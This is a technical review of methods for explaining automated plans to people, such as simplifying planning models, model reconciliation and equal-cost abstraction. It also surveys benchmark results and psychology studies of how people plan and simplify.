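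The simplified model keeps only the mixing action, its need for a whisk, and the goal of having batter. As a witness, the robot describes an attempt to make the cake in which it gets as far as mixing and has to stop because there is no whisk. This one failed attempt is enough to show that the task is impossible, because no other action in the simplified model makes batter.

### If the robot had a whisk

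Suppose that the user now finds a whisk in a drawer, and that there are enough ingredients for a single attempt at mixing. The robot's chance of getting batter depends on which model one looks at:

| Model | Best chance of getting batter |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 |
| Without the fact about bubbles | 0.75 |
| Without the fact that mixing uses up the ingredients | 1 |
| Determinized | 1 |

In the determinized model, the robot chooses "mix and get batter". The third model still includes chance, but the ingredients never run out, so the robot can keep mixing until it succeeds. Five attempts would give it a 99.9% chance of success.

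Klößner and colleagues give a similar example with a truck that has to drive down two roads, one after the other, to deliver a package. Each road has an 80% chance of being clear, and a blocked road stays blocked, so the real chance of success is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the model leaves out whether the second road is blocked, the truck can keep trying that road until it gets through, and the chance of success rises to 0.8. In the determinized model, the chance of success is 1.

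All of these simplifications are universally sound, but that doesn't limit how much they can overstate the chance of success. If the user asks why the robot can't promise more than an 80% chance of batter, the system has to reject the last two models in the table, but it can use the one that only leaves out the bubbles.

If the user instead asks why the robot can't make batter in three minutes, the determinized model correctly shows that mixing takes at least four minutes, but it also shows mixing as always succeeding.

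Planners that rely on determinization run into trouble for the same reason. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (2024) notes that determinization leads to bad policies when the useful outcomes are unlikely, and that adding a penalty to unlikely outcomes can prevent this. Such a penalty would be risky in an explanation. Suppose there are plenty of ingredients, and each attempt at making batter takes four minutes and has a 75% chance of success. Batter then takes 5 minutes and 20 seconds on average. A two-minute penalty would raise the time in the determinized model to six minutes, and the explanation would wrongly imply that the robot can't average less than that.

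### Searching for a simple model

The system still has to choose which transformations to use. Trying every combination takes too long, so Sreedharan and colleagues propose a stratified search, which deals with one kind of transformation before considering the rest. The search begins with state abstraction. It starts from the smallest possible model and adds facts back until the criterion holds.

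The first model contains only the facts in the goal. For the chef, that is the fact that there is a cake. The search then tries models with one more fact, then two more, and so on. This is one path through those models, using only the three actions listed at the start:

| Facts in the model | How the robot could get a cake | Does the criterion hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Bake, which no longer requires anything | No |
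| Cake, batter | Mix by hand, then bake | No |
| Cake, batter, whisk | Use the industrial mixer, then bake | No |
| Cake, batter, whisk, being in a factory | It can't | Yes |

The third model fails because it omits the fact about the factory, which is the only thing that stops the robot from using an industrial mixer. No other set of three facts works either. If the model leaves out the batter, the robot can bake straight away, and if it leaves out the whisk, the robot can mix by hand.

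Suppose the full model has twenty facts besides the cake. There are 1,351 ways to add up to three of them, compared with 1,048,576 ways to add any number. Each test requires solving a planning problem, but the early problems are tiny. The search can also stop at the first size that works. Klößner and colleagues show that adding a fact back never moves the estimated chance of success further from the truth, so a model that already rules out the cake will still do so with more facts in it. If several models of the same size meet the criterion, the search keeps the one that scores lowest on the measure used as a proxy for human effort.

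After choosing a model, the search tries the other three transformations on it. It determinizes the model and keeps the result if the criterion still holds, then does the same with decomposition and finally with local approximation. For the chef, all three succeed. Local approximation can remove the industrial mixer and, with it, the fact about the factory, which the search had to add only to keep the mixer out of use.

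The method settles on the fewest facts before the later steps run, so it can miss a model that has an extra fact but would end up simpler. For instance, the extra fact could be a landmark near the start of the task, which would let the robot leave out most of the plan. The search is much faster than trying every combination, but it doesn't guarantee the minimal explanatory model.

The order of the steps often doesn't matter. The system can delete facts in any order, one at a time or all at once, and get the same model. It can also determinize before or after either of the other two steps. Order does matter for decomposition and local approximation. Sreedharan and colleagues show that pruning after the goal has changed removes at least as many facts and actions as pruning before. For example, a model for making a cake has to keep the baking step, which can be pruned once the goal changes to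 making batter.

Their argument assumes that the system stops building its list of reachable facts as soon as the goal appears. An easier goal appears sooner, so the system leaves out more actions. But the proof that pruning is sound requires a complete list, and stopping early can remove an action the robot needs. Suppose the goal is to have batter and clean hands, and mixing makes the robot's hands dirty. The robot starts with clean hands, and facts never come off the list, so both parts of the goal are on it as soon as mixing adds batter. Washing requires dirty hands, which mixing adds at the same step, so a system that stops there leaves washing out. The task is then impossible in the pruned model, although the robot could actually mix the batter and then wash its hands.

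Completing the list avoids this error, but then the goal doesn't affect what the system removes, and the two steps give the same result in either order. A safer way to use the easier goal is to work backwards from it and remove the actions that can't contribute to it. Sreedharan and colleagues used this kind of method to prepare the model for their user study.

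## Theory: fitting the detail to the person and the question

The search described above gives the same simplified model to everyone who asks the same question. But if a mission controller and a battery engineer both ask why a Mars rover is driving back to its base, an answer that helps one could be useless to the other. Several methods try to fit the detail to the person or to the comparison the person has in mind. These methods differ in what the system has to know about the person and in how much reasoning the person has to do.

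### Correcting the person's model

Model reconciliation assumes that a plan puzzles a person because their model of the task differs from the robot's. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, the robot's plan is optimal in the robot's model, but in the person's model another plan may look better, or the robot's plan may not seem to work at all. The robot explains the plan by correcting the person's model.

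The method writes each model as a set of short statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm". One correction adds or removes one statement, and it must bring the person's model closer to the robot's. Let *C*(*π*, *M*) be the cost of plan *π* in model *M*, and let *C\**(*M*) be the lowest cost of any plan in *M*. If *π* is the robot's plan and *M′* is the person's model after the corrections, the explanation is complete when

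*C*(*π*, *M′*) = *C\**(*M′*).

In other words, the person's corrected model contains no cheaper plan. The smallest set of corrections that achieves this is the minimally complete explanation.

The paper's example is Fetch, a wheeled robot that can topple if it drives with its arm out. It has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before moving, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To move a block, it picks it up, tucks its arm, drives, and puts the block down. Someone who didn't know about the risk of toppling would leave the tucking out of the plan. One correction, "moving requires a tucked arm", makes the robot's plan the best one in that person's model.

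Later information can undo this explanation. Suppose the person learns that moving also requires a lowered torso. They still don't know that tucking the arm lowers it, so the plan seems to be missing a step. A slightly longer explanation avoids the problem by stating that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. The plan then remains the best one whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. The paper calls such explanations monotonic.

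How much a minimal explanation leaves out depends on the task. In block-stacking tests, the person's model differed from the robot's in ten places, but two or three corrections were enough. In delivery problems with five differences, four or five corrections were needed. Searching for a minimal explanation is slow, because *n* differences give 2^*n* possible sets of corrections. On one blocks problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

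The inferential gap arises because the method assumes that the person can plan as well as the planner. If the person can't, an explanation that is complete by the method's standard may still be one short sentence that leaves them to compare the plan with every alternative. A person who already has the right model gets no explanation, because there is nothing to correct. The paper suggests that later work could represent people with different reasoning abilities by using near-best plans or a short list of the best plans.

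### Locating the person by their question

Model reconciliation also requires the robot to know the person's model in advance. In *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) make the weaker assumption that the person's model is the robot's model with some facts missing. The robot doesn't have to know which ones.

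The possible models form a lattice. The robot's full model is at the bottom, and each step up removes one fact, as in state abstraction. If five facts might be missing, there are up to 32 models. The robot uses the person's foil to narrow down the models, then adds the least detail needed to rule out the foil.

Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021), in *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior*, describe a rover that can take a rock sample only if its battery is above 75%. It has to visit its lander to recharge, so it plans to drive there, recharge, drive to the rock and take the sample. An operator asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock. That route works only in models without the 75% requirement, so the operator's model must be one of those. The operator may or may not know about the rover's storage and solar panels.

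The rover doesn't need to know which model the operator has. In a fixed sequence of steps, whether the battery is charged when the rover needs it depends only on the steps that change the battery, not on facts about storage. The battery requirement therefore rules out the direct route in every model the operator could have. The system only has to examine the simplest models in which the foil works, and the least demanding explanation for those is also the least demanding for the operator's actual model.

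An engineer might instead ask why the rover doesn't drive straight to the rock and charge from its solar cells there. The battery requirement doesn't rule out this route, so the rover explains that solar charging requires active panels, which it doesn't have.

A foil reveals a fact the person is missing, but it doesn't prove which facts they know. The system can't conclude that the engineer knows about the battery requirement, because the engineer's route also works in a model without that requirement, where the charging stop is merely pointless.

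For one foil, a single fact is always enough, because a plan that fails must break at least one condition. The system can try each fact and choose the one that requires the fewest changes to the person's model. With several foils, one fact may rule out only some of them. Finding the set of facts that rules out every foil with the fewest changes is a version of the set cover problem. Even deciding whether *k* facts are enough is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

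Sreedharan and colleagues therefore also use a greedy algorithm. At each step it adds the fact that takes the least effort to explain per foil it newly rules out. Suppose a colleague suggests six routes for the robot that carries the post. A locked door rules out routes 1, 2 and 3, a wet floor rules out 4, 5 and 6, and a meeting in the corridor rules out 1, 2, 4 and 5. All three facts take equal effort to explain. The algorithm starts with the meeting because it rules out the most routes, then adds the door and the floor to rule out routes 3 and 6, even though the door and the floor would have been enough without the meeting.

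The 2021 paper states that the greedy explanation never costs more than ln *k* times the cheapest, where *k* is the largest number of foils that one fact rules out. This example shows that the bound is slightly too low, because it allows a cost of about 2.8 (ln 4 × 2) and the algorithm used three facts. The standard bound for this algorithm replaces ln *k* with 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, which allows a cost of about 4.2 here. In tests on satellite problems with four foils, the greedy explanations cost about 1.4% more than the cheapest ones and took about 68% less time to find.

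The quickest fact to state may not be the easiest to understand. A robot putting away groceries follows storage rules, such as medicines going in the medicine cabinet, and has limits on how it can grip and reach things. Most people can understand the rules, but understanding the limits takes some knowledge of robotics. The designer can arrange the lattice so that the easier facts come first. The search then adds a penalty to the harder facts, so it uses them only when the easier ones don't rule out the foil.

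If a foil works but costs more than the robot's plan, the system adds details until the foil's cost in the person's model exceeds the cost of the robot's plan. The greedy algorithm's guarantee no longer applies, because details can matter in combination. For example, if the person's route looks five minutes faster than the robot's and two omitted details each add three minutes to it, neither detail is enough alone, but both together are.

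People may also be wrong about the task, which the 2018 version didn't allow for. The robot can then no longer tell from the foil which facts are missing, because the person may know of a fact but be mistaken about it. The 2021 version instead starts from a model with every fact removed and finds facts that rule out the foil when added back. The robot then tells the person everything its model contains about those facts. The foil still fails even if the person has other mistaken beliefs, for the same reason that storage didn't matter to the rover's battery. The robot doesn't need to know the person's model, but the explanation may be much longer than with model reconciliation and repeat a lot that the person already knows. The method also assumes that the person doesn't believe in facts that the robot's model lacks altogether.

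This method leaves the person much less to work out than model reconciliation does, because they only have to follow their own suggested route to the step where it fails. Sreedharan and colleagues say this also makes it suitable when a question comes from a gap in reasoning rather than in knowledge. For example, someone who was told about the battery but couldn't keep every detail in mind might propose the same direct route as someone who never knew about it.

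The trade-off is that the method shows only that the suggested routes fail or are worse than the rover's plan, not that the plan is better than routes nobody has suggested. If the operator thinks of another route, the rover has to start again, but details added later never make a rejected route work.

### Starting from the person's vocabulary

Vasileiou and Yeoh, in *PLEASE* (2023), start from the words the person knows. They argue that a robot rarely knows much about a person's model. If its estimate of that model includes only what it is sure the person knows, it will treat them as almost completely ignorant and explain far too much. A list of words the person knows is easier to obtain. The list can include words whose role in the task the person doesn't understand, and the robot can combine it with whatever it knows about the person's beliefs.

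The method represents knowledge as logical statements and removes unfamiliar terms by "knowledge forgetting". To forget a term, the system combines each pair of statements in which one asserts the term and the other denies it into a new statement without the term. It then discards every statement that mentions the term.

For example, a person asks why the robot can't get into the study. The robot's explanation has four statements:

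- The robot is carrying a tray.
- The study door is shut.
- If the door is shut, its latch is engaged.
- If the robot is carrying a tray and the latch is engaged, it can't get in.

The person knows about trays and doors but has never heard of the latch. Forgetting the latch combines the last two statements into "If the robot is carrying a tray and the door is shut, it can't get in." The explanation now has three statements, and the conclusion still follows from them.

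Forgetting the latch keeps the obstacle but describes it in other terms, whereas deleting the latch from a planning model would remove the obstacle and let the robot walk in. Any conclusion that doesn't mention the forgotten term still follows, and every new statement is true if the old ones were. Forgetting also shortens the person's reasoning from two steps to one, because they can go straight from the shut door to the conclusion without first inferring anything about the latch.

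The system could forget everything except the conclusion, and the explanation would then only repeat that the robot can't get in. Vasileiou and Yeoh prevent this by setting a maximum length and stopping as soon as the explanation is short enough. Their algorithm gets an explanation from an existing model reconciliation program and tries forgetting different sets of terms, but never terms that appear in the person's vocabulary or in the question. If no set brings the explanation under the limit, the algorithm gets another one from the program.

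Under this rule, the explanation can still contain unfamiliar words, because the system forgets nothing if the first version is already short enough. Forgetting a term can also increase the number of statements. If three statements assert a term and four deny it, combining every pair can replace those seven statements with twelve.

The computational tests also show how much reasoning this method can leave to the person. For the longest plan, which had 27 actions, the shortest explanation of why the plan was the best had 85 statements. With a limit of 80% of that length, the system forgot 17 terms and reduced the explanation to 68 statements. This counts as a success under the method because the conclusion follows logically from those statements and what the person already believes. Few people could follow that inference, so the method still assumes perfect reasoning, as model reconciliation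 does.

### Finding what makes one plan worse

The remaining method assumes nothing about what the person knows. The 2021 system of Krarup and colleagues could show users that the plan they had asked about was worse, but not why. To find the reason, Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2024), remove details from both versions of the task until the two plans are equal in quality. They then name the removed details as the cause of the difference.

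Their example is a delivery of meat and cereals. The planner chooses a refrigerated truck, which delivers the cereals first and takes 25 minutes. A user asks for the ordinary truck. The meat spoils after 22 minutes outside a refrigerator, so the ordinary truck has to deliver it first, on a longer route that takes 35 minutes. If the meat didn't spoil, the ordinary truck could use the 25-minute route too. The system can therefore report that the ordinary truck is slower because the meat spoils.

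As with the earlier simplifications, removing detail can only make the task easier. The system can remove a fact from the whole model or only from the actions' preconditions. It can also let an action take any length of time, or let a scheduled event, such as the meat spoiling, happen whenever the planner chooses.

Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), define two measures of how good such a change is. Let *π* be the original plan and *π*_c the plan that meets the user's constraint. After the system removes detail *α*, the best plans are *π*_α and *π*_cα. *M* is a plan's cost, and *D* is the absolute difference in cost between two plans. Then

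convergence = 1 − *D*(*π*_α, *π*_cα) / *D*(*π*, *π*_c)

perturbation = *D*(*π*, *π*_α) / *M*(*π*).

Convergence measures how much of the difference disappears when the system removes the detail. Perturbation measures how much the removal changes the cost of the original plan. The best explanation has a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0.

Suppose Truck 1 takes a bridge and finishes in 40 minutes. Truck 2 is too heavy for the bridge, so it takes a longer road and finishes in 60 minutes. Each truck spends 10 minutes loading. The bridge takes 20 minutes to cross, and roadworks add 10 minutes to the trip on the longer road.

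| What the model leaves out | Truck 1 (minutes) | Truck 2 (minutes) | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| The bridge's weight limit | 40 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| All driving times | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The roadworks | 40 | 50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The time to cross the bridge | 20 | 60 | −1 | 0.5 |

Without the weight limit, Truck 2 can also use the bridge, so the difference disappears and Truck 1's plan stays the same. Removing all driving times also makes the plans equal, but it removes most of the task ((40 − 10) / 40 = 0.75). The resulting explanation, "Truck 2 is slower because driving takes time", is true but not very useful. The roadworks explain half of the difference.

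The last row is a counterexample to the 2026 paper's claim that removing details never widens the difference, which would keep convergence between 0 and 1. If crossing the bridge takes no time, only Truck 1 benefits, and the difference grows from 20 minutes to 40.

Convergence is also less informative when the user's constraint makes the task impossible. There is then no second cost to compare, so the method uses the original plan's cost plus a large penalty as the difference, and a high score mostly reflects the size of that penalty. For example, if the penalty is 1,000 minutes, any change that lets Truck 2 finish in 60 minutes scores 1 − 20/1,040, or about 0.98, even though Truck 2 is still 20 minutes slower than Truck 1.

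The 2024 system tests single removals first, then pairs, and so on. It prioritizes the fewest removals, then the smallest change to the original plan's cost. For each test, it plans both versions of the task again. The system found its first answer to the delivery question in 20 seconds, but needed nearly three hours to explain why a planetary rover without sampling equipment couldn't complete its mission.

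The answers are also far from unique. In the delivery problem, 489 of the 585 combinations of removals that the system tried made the plans equal. Many of these probably include unnecessary removals, but eight tied for best. The first of the eight that the system found removed the fact that goods are in a truck, so the refrigerated truck could keep the meat fresh from the depot while the ordinary truck delivered it. That makes the two plans equal, but nobody would accept it as the reason the ordinary truck is slower. In this method, calling a detail "the cause" means only that removing it is enough to make the plans equal.

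Equal-cost abstraction works in the opposite direction from the lattice method. For the question about Truck 2, the lattice method would start with a small model and add the weight limit, which rules out the bridge, while equal-cost abstraction would start with the full model and remove the limit, which makes the bridge available. Both identify the same detail, but the lattice method leaves the person with a small model in which they can check the answer. Equal-cost abstraction finds the cause in a model almost as large as the original, so it narrows the inferential gap only if the person can see how the cause makes the difference or is willing to trust the system.

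The two methods can also give different answers when a foil has more than one flaw. Suppose Truck 2 is too heavy for the bridge and its driver has no permit to cross. Either fact rules out the bridge, so an explanation from the lattice method needs only one of them. Equal-cost abstraction has to remove both before the plans match. The shorter answer is enough for someone who only wants to know why Truck 2 isn't using the bridge. But a manager who heard only about the weight limit might pay to strengthen the bridge, and Truck 2 would still have to take the long road because its driver has no permit.

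## Computational tests: solver effort as a stand-in for human effort

All of these methods have to search through many versions of a planning model. Researchers have tested the searches without users, on benchmark tasks mostly from planning competitions. They recorded how long each search took and how much simpler the result was, where "simpler" meant a shorter description or less work for a planning program (a solver).

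### How much simpler the models became

Sreedharan and colleagues ran their stratified search on 63 problems from seven domains. A domain is a family of similar tasks, such as stacking blocks or flying passengers between cities. In Blocksworld, Elevators and Zenotravel, the question was why no policy could cost less than five. In Bottleneck it was why the task was impossible, and in the other three it was why no policy was certain to succeed. These are the averages for each domain:

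| Domain | Description size, before and after | Solver time, before and after (seconds) | Search time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 67.4 → 25.4 | 1.6 → 1.2 | 97 |
| Elevators | 75.4 → 7.9 | 58 → 1.1 | 9.7 |
| Zenotravel | 81 → 26.2 | 534 → 1.3 | 11,357 |
| Bottleneck | 145 → 116.3 | 60 → 1.6 | 56 |
| Horizon-Constrained Blocksworld | 115 → 63.2 | 1.03 → 0.88 | 6,477 |
| Drive | 421.5 → 51 | 0.06 → 0.13 | 1.3 |
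| Exploding Blocksworld | 77.4 → 19.1 | 54 → 0.17 | 11.6 |

The description shrank in every domain, and the solver was faster in all but Drive. So ordinary benchmark problems have simpler models that are still enough to answer the question, and a program can find them without a designer deciding what to leave out.

The size of the reductions is harder to interpret. Every cost question used the same bound of five, and the solver ignored differences in cost between actions, so the question was effectively "Why can't this take fewer than five steps?" If the best policy takes twenty steps, a simplified model in which it takes five is still enough to answer that question, so the search can remove most of the detail. A user who wanted to know why the policy couldn't be any shorter would set the bound at twenty, and the model would have to keep more of the detail.

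Some of the speed-up may also come from a change of solver. Sreedharan and colleagues used one program for cost problems that involve chance and another, Fast Downward, for problems that don't. Once the search has determinized a model, Fast Downward can solve it. Average solving times in the three cost domains ranged from under 2 seconds to nearly 9 minutes before simplification, and from 1.1 to 1.3 seconds after. The final times seem to reflect the program's startup time more than the difficulty of the problems, though the averages alone can't confirm this.

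The tests also included only problems that the solvers could finish within 30 minutes. That was necessary for a comparison, but it excluded the largest models, which people presumably need the most help with.

### The time it takes to find a simpler model

In four of the seven domains (Blocksworld, Horizon-Constrained Blocksworld, Drive and Zenotravel), finding the explanation took longer than solving the original problem. The solver needed about 9 minutes for an average Zenotravel problem, while the search for a simpler version took more than three hours. In Horizon-Constrained Blocksworld, the solver needed one second and the search nearly two hours. In the other three domains, the search was faster than solving the original problem, which is possible because the search starts with tiny models and may never have to solve a large one.

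Sreedharan and colleagues also timed each transformation in five of the domains. Decomposition, which has to find landmarks, was the slowest, taking from 1.1 seconds in Drive to 21.5 seconds in Bottleneck. The other three each took less than a hundredth of a second. But decomposition took only 3.3 seconds in Zenotravel, so it can't account for a three-hour search. Most of that time must have gone on testing candidate models, so testing fewer of them would save far more time than finding landmarks faster.

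The greedy algorithm for personalised explanations is one way to test fewer candidates. To evaluate it, Sreedharan and colleagues used 30 problems from each of five domains. In each domain, they randomly chose half of the kinds of fact as the ones a person might not know about. They made foils by planning in models that lacked some of those facts and keeping the plans that failed in the full model. The table compares the greedy algorithm with an exact search, which always finds the explanation that makes the fewest changes to the person's model.

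| Domain | Four foils: exact, greedy (seconds) | Extra cost of greedy explanation | One foil: exact, greedy (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 8.8, 5.2 | 4.0% | 1.5, 1.3 |
| Woodworking | 24.7, 12.1 | 6.3% | 2.8, 3.4 |
| Satellite | 18.7, 5.9 | 1.4% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Rover | 203.8, 49.3 | 5.1% | 7.9, 19.2 |
| Barman | 25.0, 10.3 | 7.3% | 2.4, 3.6 |

With four foils, the greedy algorithm took 40% to 76% less time than the exact search, and its explanations were only slightly longer. With one foil, it was slower in three of the five domains because it first works out which foils each fact rules out, which is wasted effort when a single fact is enough. The exact search is therefore often better for a user who asks about one alternative at a time. Sreedharan and colleagues also tried guiding the search with an estimate of the remaining effort. With four foils, this found explanations that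 required as little effort as those from the exact search, in 5% to 21% less time.

These explanations varied widely in how much they could leave out. In Rover, telling the person every fact they might be missing would have taken roughly 170 to 190 changes to their model, while the smallest explanation for four foils took about 11. In Sokoban, the smallest explanation took 136 changes, well over half of the total for that domain.

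Foils that work but cost too much seem to need longer explanations than foils that fail. Sreedharan and colleagues tested foils of the first kind on five problems in each of four modified domains. The explanations took 7 to 10 seconds to find and used between 4 and 6.6 kinds of fact on average, compared with at most 2.3 for the lowest-cost explanations of foils that fail. The two tests used different problems, so the comparison is rough.

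### Searching for the cause of a difference

Equal-cost abstraction, which removes details until two plans cost the same, is slower because it plans again for every candidate. In the 2024 tests, Krarup and colleagues gave the planner a fixed time allowance for each problem, and the search times are almost exact multiples of it. With a 140-second allowance, the first answers to two questions about a satellite arrived after 420 and 280 seconds. The planetary rover question that took nearly three hours had a 40-second allowance, which the search used about 257 times. These figures therefore show how many times the planner ran and are a poor guide to how hard each problem was.

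Krarup and colleagues accept that this is too slow for a quick exchange with a user. But they point out that ground teams spend several hours planning one day of a rover's operations, so such a team could tolerate the wait.

In *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues reduce the number of candidates. The order in which details are removed doesn't matter, so the system only needs to test each set once. In a rover problem with 66 removable details, there are 274,560 ways to remove three of them in order, but only 45,760 different sets of three. The system also skips any set that contains a smaller set that already works. It stops adding to a set once the user's version of the task costs no more than the original plan, because further removals could only distort the original plan.

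The experiments measure the benefit of testing promising candidates first. Krarup and colleagues compared three ways of choosing those candidates on 42 problems from four competition domains, using two planners. The results don't show how much time the pruning saves, because every search used it, including the baseline, a plain breadth-first search. In the table, a "full" answer removes the whole difference in cost between the two plans, and a "best" answer does so without changing the cost of the original plan.

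| What the search tests first | First full answer (seconds) | First best answer (seconds) | Full answers found per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference (breadth-first) | 323 | 429 | 6 |
| Smallest remaining difference between the two plans | 232 | 339 | 8 |
| Smallest change in the original plan's cost | 252 | 356 | 8 |
| Fewest changes to the original plan's actions | 218 | 327 | 6 |

The last two rules come from a study of how people explain such differences, which found that they tended to leave the original plan unchanged. Preferring candidates that changed the fewest actions cut the time to a full answer by about a third and the time to a best answer by about a quarter. But it was only 14 seconds faster to a full answer and 12 seconds faster to a best answer than the rule that looks only at the remaining difference, and the other rule based on human explanations was slower than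 both. Most of the gain seems to come from having some guidance, and there is little evidence that human preferences make especially good guidance.

Krarup and colleagues also tried to speed up the planner by removing details that had nothing to do with the question, such as a safety check that every truck must pass before it leaves. This is close to what model simplification does for a person, and the results were not promising. The planner usually kept looking for better plans until its time ran out, so an easier problem didn't finish any sooner. Competition tasks rarely contain a large part that one can remove separately. Krarup and colleagues think real tasks with long safety procedures might benefit more. Their constraints were random and often made the task impossible, so the timings may not carry over to questions people would ask.

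### Does a solver's effort predict a person's?

The two measures of simplicity in the stratified search tests, description size and solver time, don't always agree. In Drive, the description shrank to about an eighth of its original size, but the solver took twice as long. In Bottleneck, the description shrank by only a fifth, but the solver became 37 times faster. For Drive, the measures give opposite predictions about whether a person would find the smaller model easier.

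A solver also does a different job from the user. It has to find the best policy from scratch, while the user already knows what the explanation is meant to show and has a witness to follow, such as a failed attempt at the cake. A good witness could make a model much easier for a person to understand without changing how long the solver takes.

Still, there is some reason to expect problems that are hard for machines to be hard for people. The measures of hardness that Franco and colleagues tested affected people's performance similarly on three quite different puzzles. *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* reports similar results for the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. A simple shortcut is to keep taking the item with the most value for its weight. This finds the best set in some problems, but in others people must first pick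 out one or more items by trying combinations before the shortcut works for the rest. People succeeded less often the more items they had to pick out this way, as an earlier study of 124 people had also found.

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* reports that the amount of text a reasoning model writes also predicts people's response times for individual problems within a task. This result matters more here than the match across kinds of problem, because a search for an explanation compares versions of the same task. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested two models at three levels of reasoning effort and found that the level made no difference to how well text length matched human times, so a designer might not have to worry much about that setting. The match could still reflect wordiness rather than the reasoning a problem requires,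 and participants in these studies didn't check claims about plans.

The strongest evidence against using solver time comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. It resembles the tasks that planners solve, and Sreedharan and colleagues used it as a benchmark. Jarušek and Pelánek (2010), in *Difficulty Rating of Sokoban Puzzle*, analysed 785 hours of play, in which people solved puzzles 2,000 times, and concluded that the puzzles that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for computers. According to the summary of their figures in *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026), human difficulty had almost no correlation with the number of possible situations (−0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and a weak one with the length of the shortest solution (0.30). Jarušek and Pelánek also found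 that neither measure could explain large differences in difficulty across three puzzles of this type.

This raises doubts about the stratified search, which removes facts first to cut the number of possible situations. If Sokoban is typical, that number barely predicts how hard a model is for a person. Wording also affects difficulty for people. When psychologists gave people puzzles with the same underlying moves but different stories, the hardest version took up to 16 times as long as the easiest. A solver given only the moves would need the same effort for every version.

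Two other measures tracked difficulty much better in Sokoban. How far a puzzle splits into parts that the player can solve separately had a correlation of 0.82 with difficulty, and a simulation of a person wandering through the possible situations instead of taking the shortest path had a correlation of 0.76. The knapsack measure similarly counts the work left after a shortcut that a person might use. So a program that imitates how people search may be a better stand-in than a fast solver. Nobody has tried this for explanations, and it might not transfer easily, because the Sokoban players were looking for a solution, while someone checking an explanation has to satisfy themselves that no better one exists.

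## Observation: how people themselves simplify when they plan and explain

To design a program that imitates human search, researchers need to know how people search. Psychologists have studied this mostly with mazes and board games. There is less research on how people explain plans to each other, though two studies from 2026 together collected more than a thousand explanations.

### What people leave out when they plan

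*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people save effort when planning by simplifying the task itself, as well as by considering only some sequences of moves. Someone crossing a living room, for example, might think about the coffee table and ignore the couch. Older accounts of human planning assumed that people hold the whole task in mind.

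In their model, a person picks a set *c* of causes and effects, such as "walking into the table stops me", and plans as if there were no others. The value of the set is

*U*(*π*_c) − |*c*|,

where *π*_c is the best plan in the simplified task, *U*(*π*_c) is how well that plan does in the real task, and |*c*| is the number of causes and effects the person has to consider. In the mazes that Ho and colleagues used, each step cost one point and so did each obstacle considered. An obstacle was therefore worth thinking about only if ignoring it would cost more than about one step.

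In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven visible obstacles, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The obstacles worth considering according to the model were mostly the ones people said they had noticed (an effect size of 0.52, which is large by the usual convention). A later experiment included obstacles that were far from the best route but still affected which route was best. The obstacles disappeared once people started to move, and 78 people then had to choose which of two places an obstacle had been in. The model predicted how accurate and how confident they were.

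People might remember some obstacles better just because of where they looked or moved. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 88 people look at the same patterns while waiting for a red dot, and 80 people follow a trail of crumbs along someone else's route. The model still predicted the planners' memories after allowing for what these two groups remembered. In another version, participants had to point at an obstacle to see it, and they were more likely to uncover the ones that mattered according to the model. Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten other predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the route and how often a standard search program ran into it. On each of the nine measures, leaving out the model reduced the fit the most or second most of all the predictors.

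Ignoring an obstacle works like state abstraction, so a person who considers only three of the seven obstacles could in principle confirm that no route in the real maze is quicker than theirs. Ho and colleagues didn't test whether participants could do this. In their model, a person may accept a slightly longer route to reduce planning effort, whereas an explanatory criterion has to hold exactly.

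These results favour measuring human effort by the number of details that bear on the question, rather than the number of possible situations, which barely predicted difficulty in Sokoban. They also suggest that deleting a detail may save little effort if the person would have ignored it anyway. But seven visible obstacles are easy to sort through. The model finds the best set by trying all 128 combinations and planning with each one. Ho and colleagues say that people don't necessarily work this way, and they leave open how people do choose. In a planning model with hundreds of facts, finding the few that matter may take most of the effort, and an agent could do that for the user.

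### How far ahead people look

People also differ in how many steps they can follow. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board, with about 12 quadrillion possible positions. They fitted a program to each player's moves. The program scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, looks ahead along the most promising lines of play, drops the poor ones, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. Across 40 players, it predicted 41% of moves exactly. It also gave some indication of how long people thought and where they looked.

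Thirty people then practised over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about one move, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their average Elo rating, a measure of skill used to rank chess players, rose by 90 points. Van Opheusden and colleagues credited 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Depth also rose and oversights fell among 1,000 people who played the game on their phones.

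The estimated depths of four to six moves are less certain than the change in depth. The later moves in such a plan are vague, and the estimate falls if the program stops searching once further search is unlikely to change its choice. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) notes that planning depth has no single definition, and measures it as the number of gems a person plans to collect in a grid puzzle. A depth of five in one task may therefore mean something different in another.

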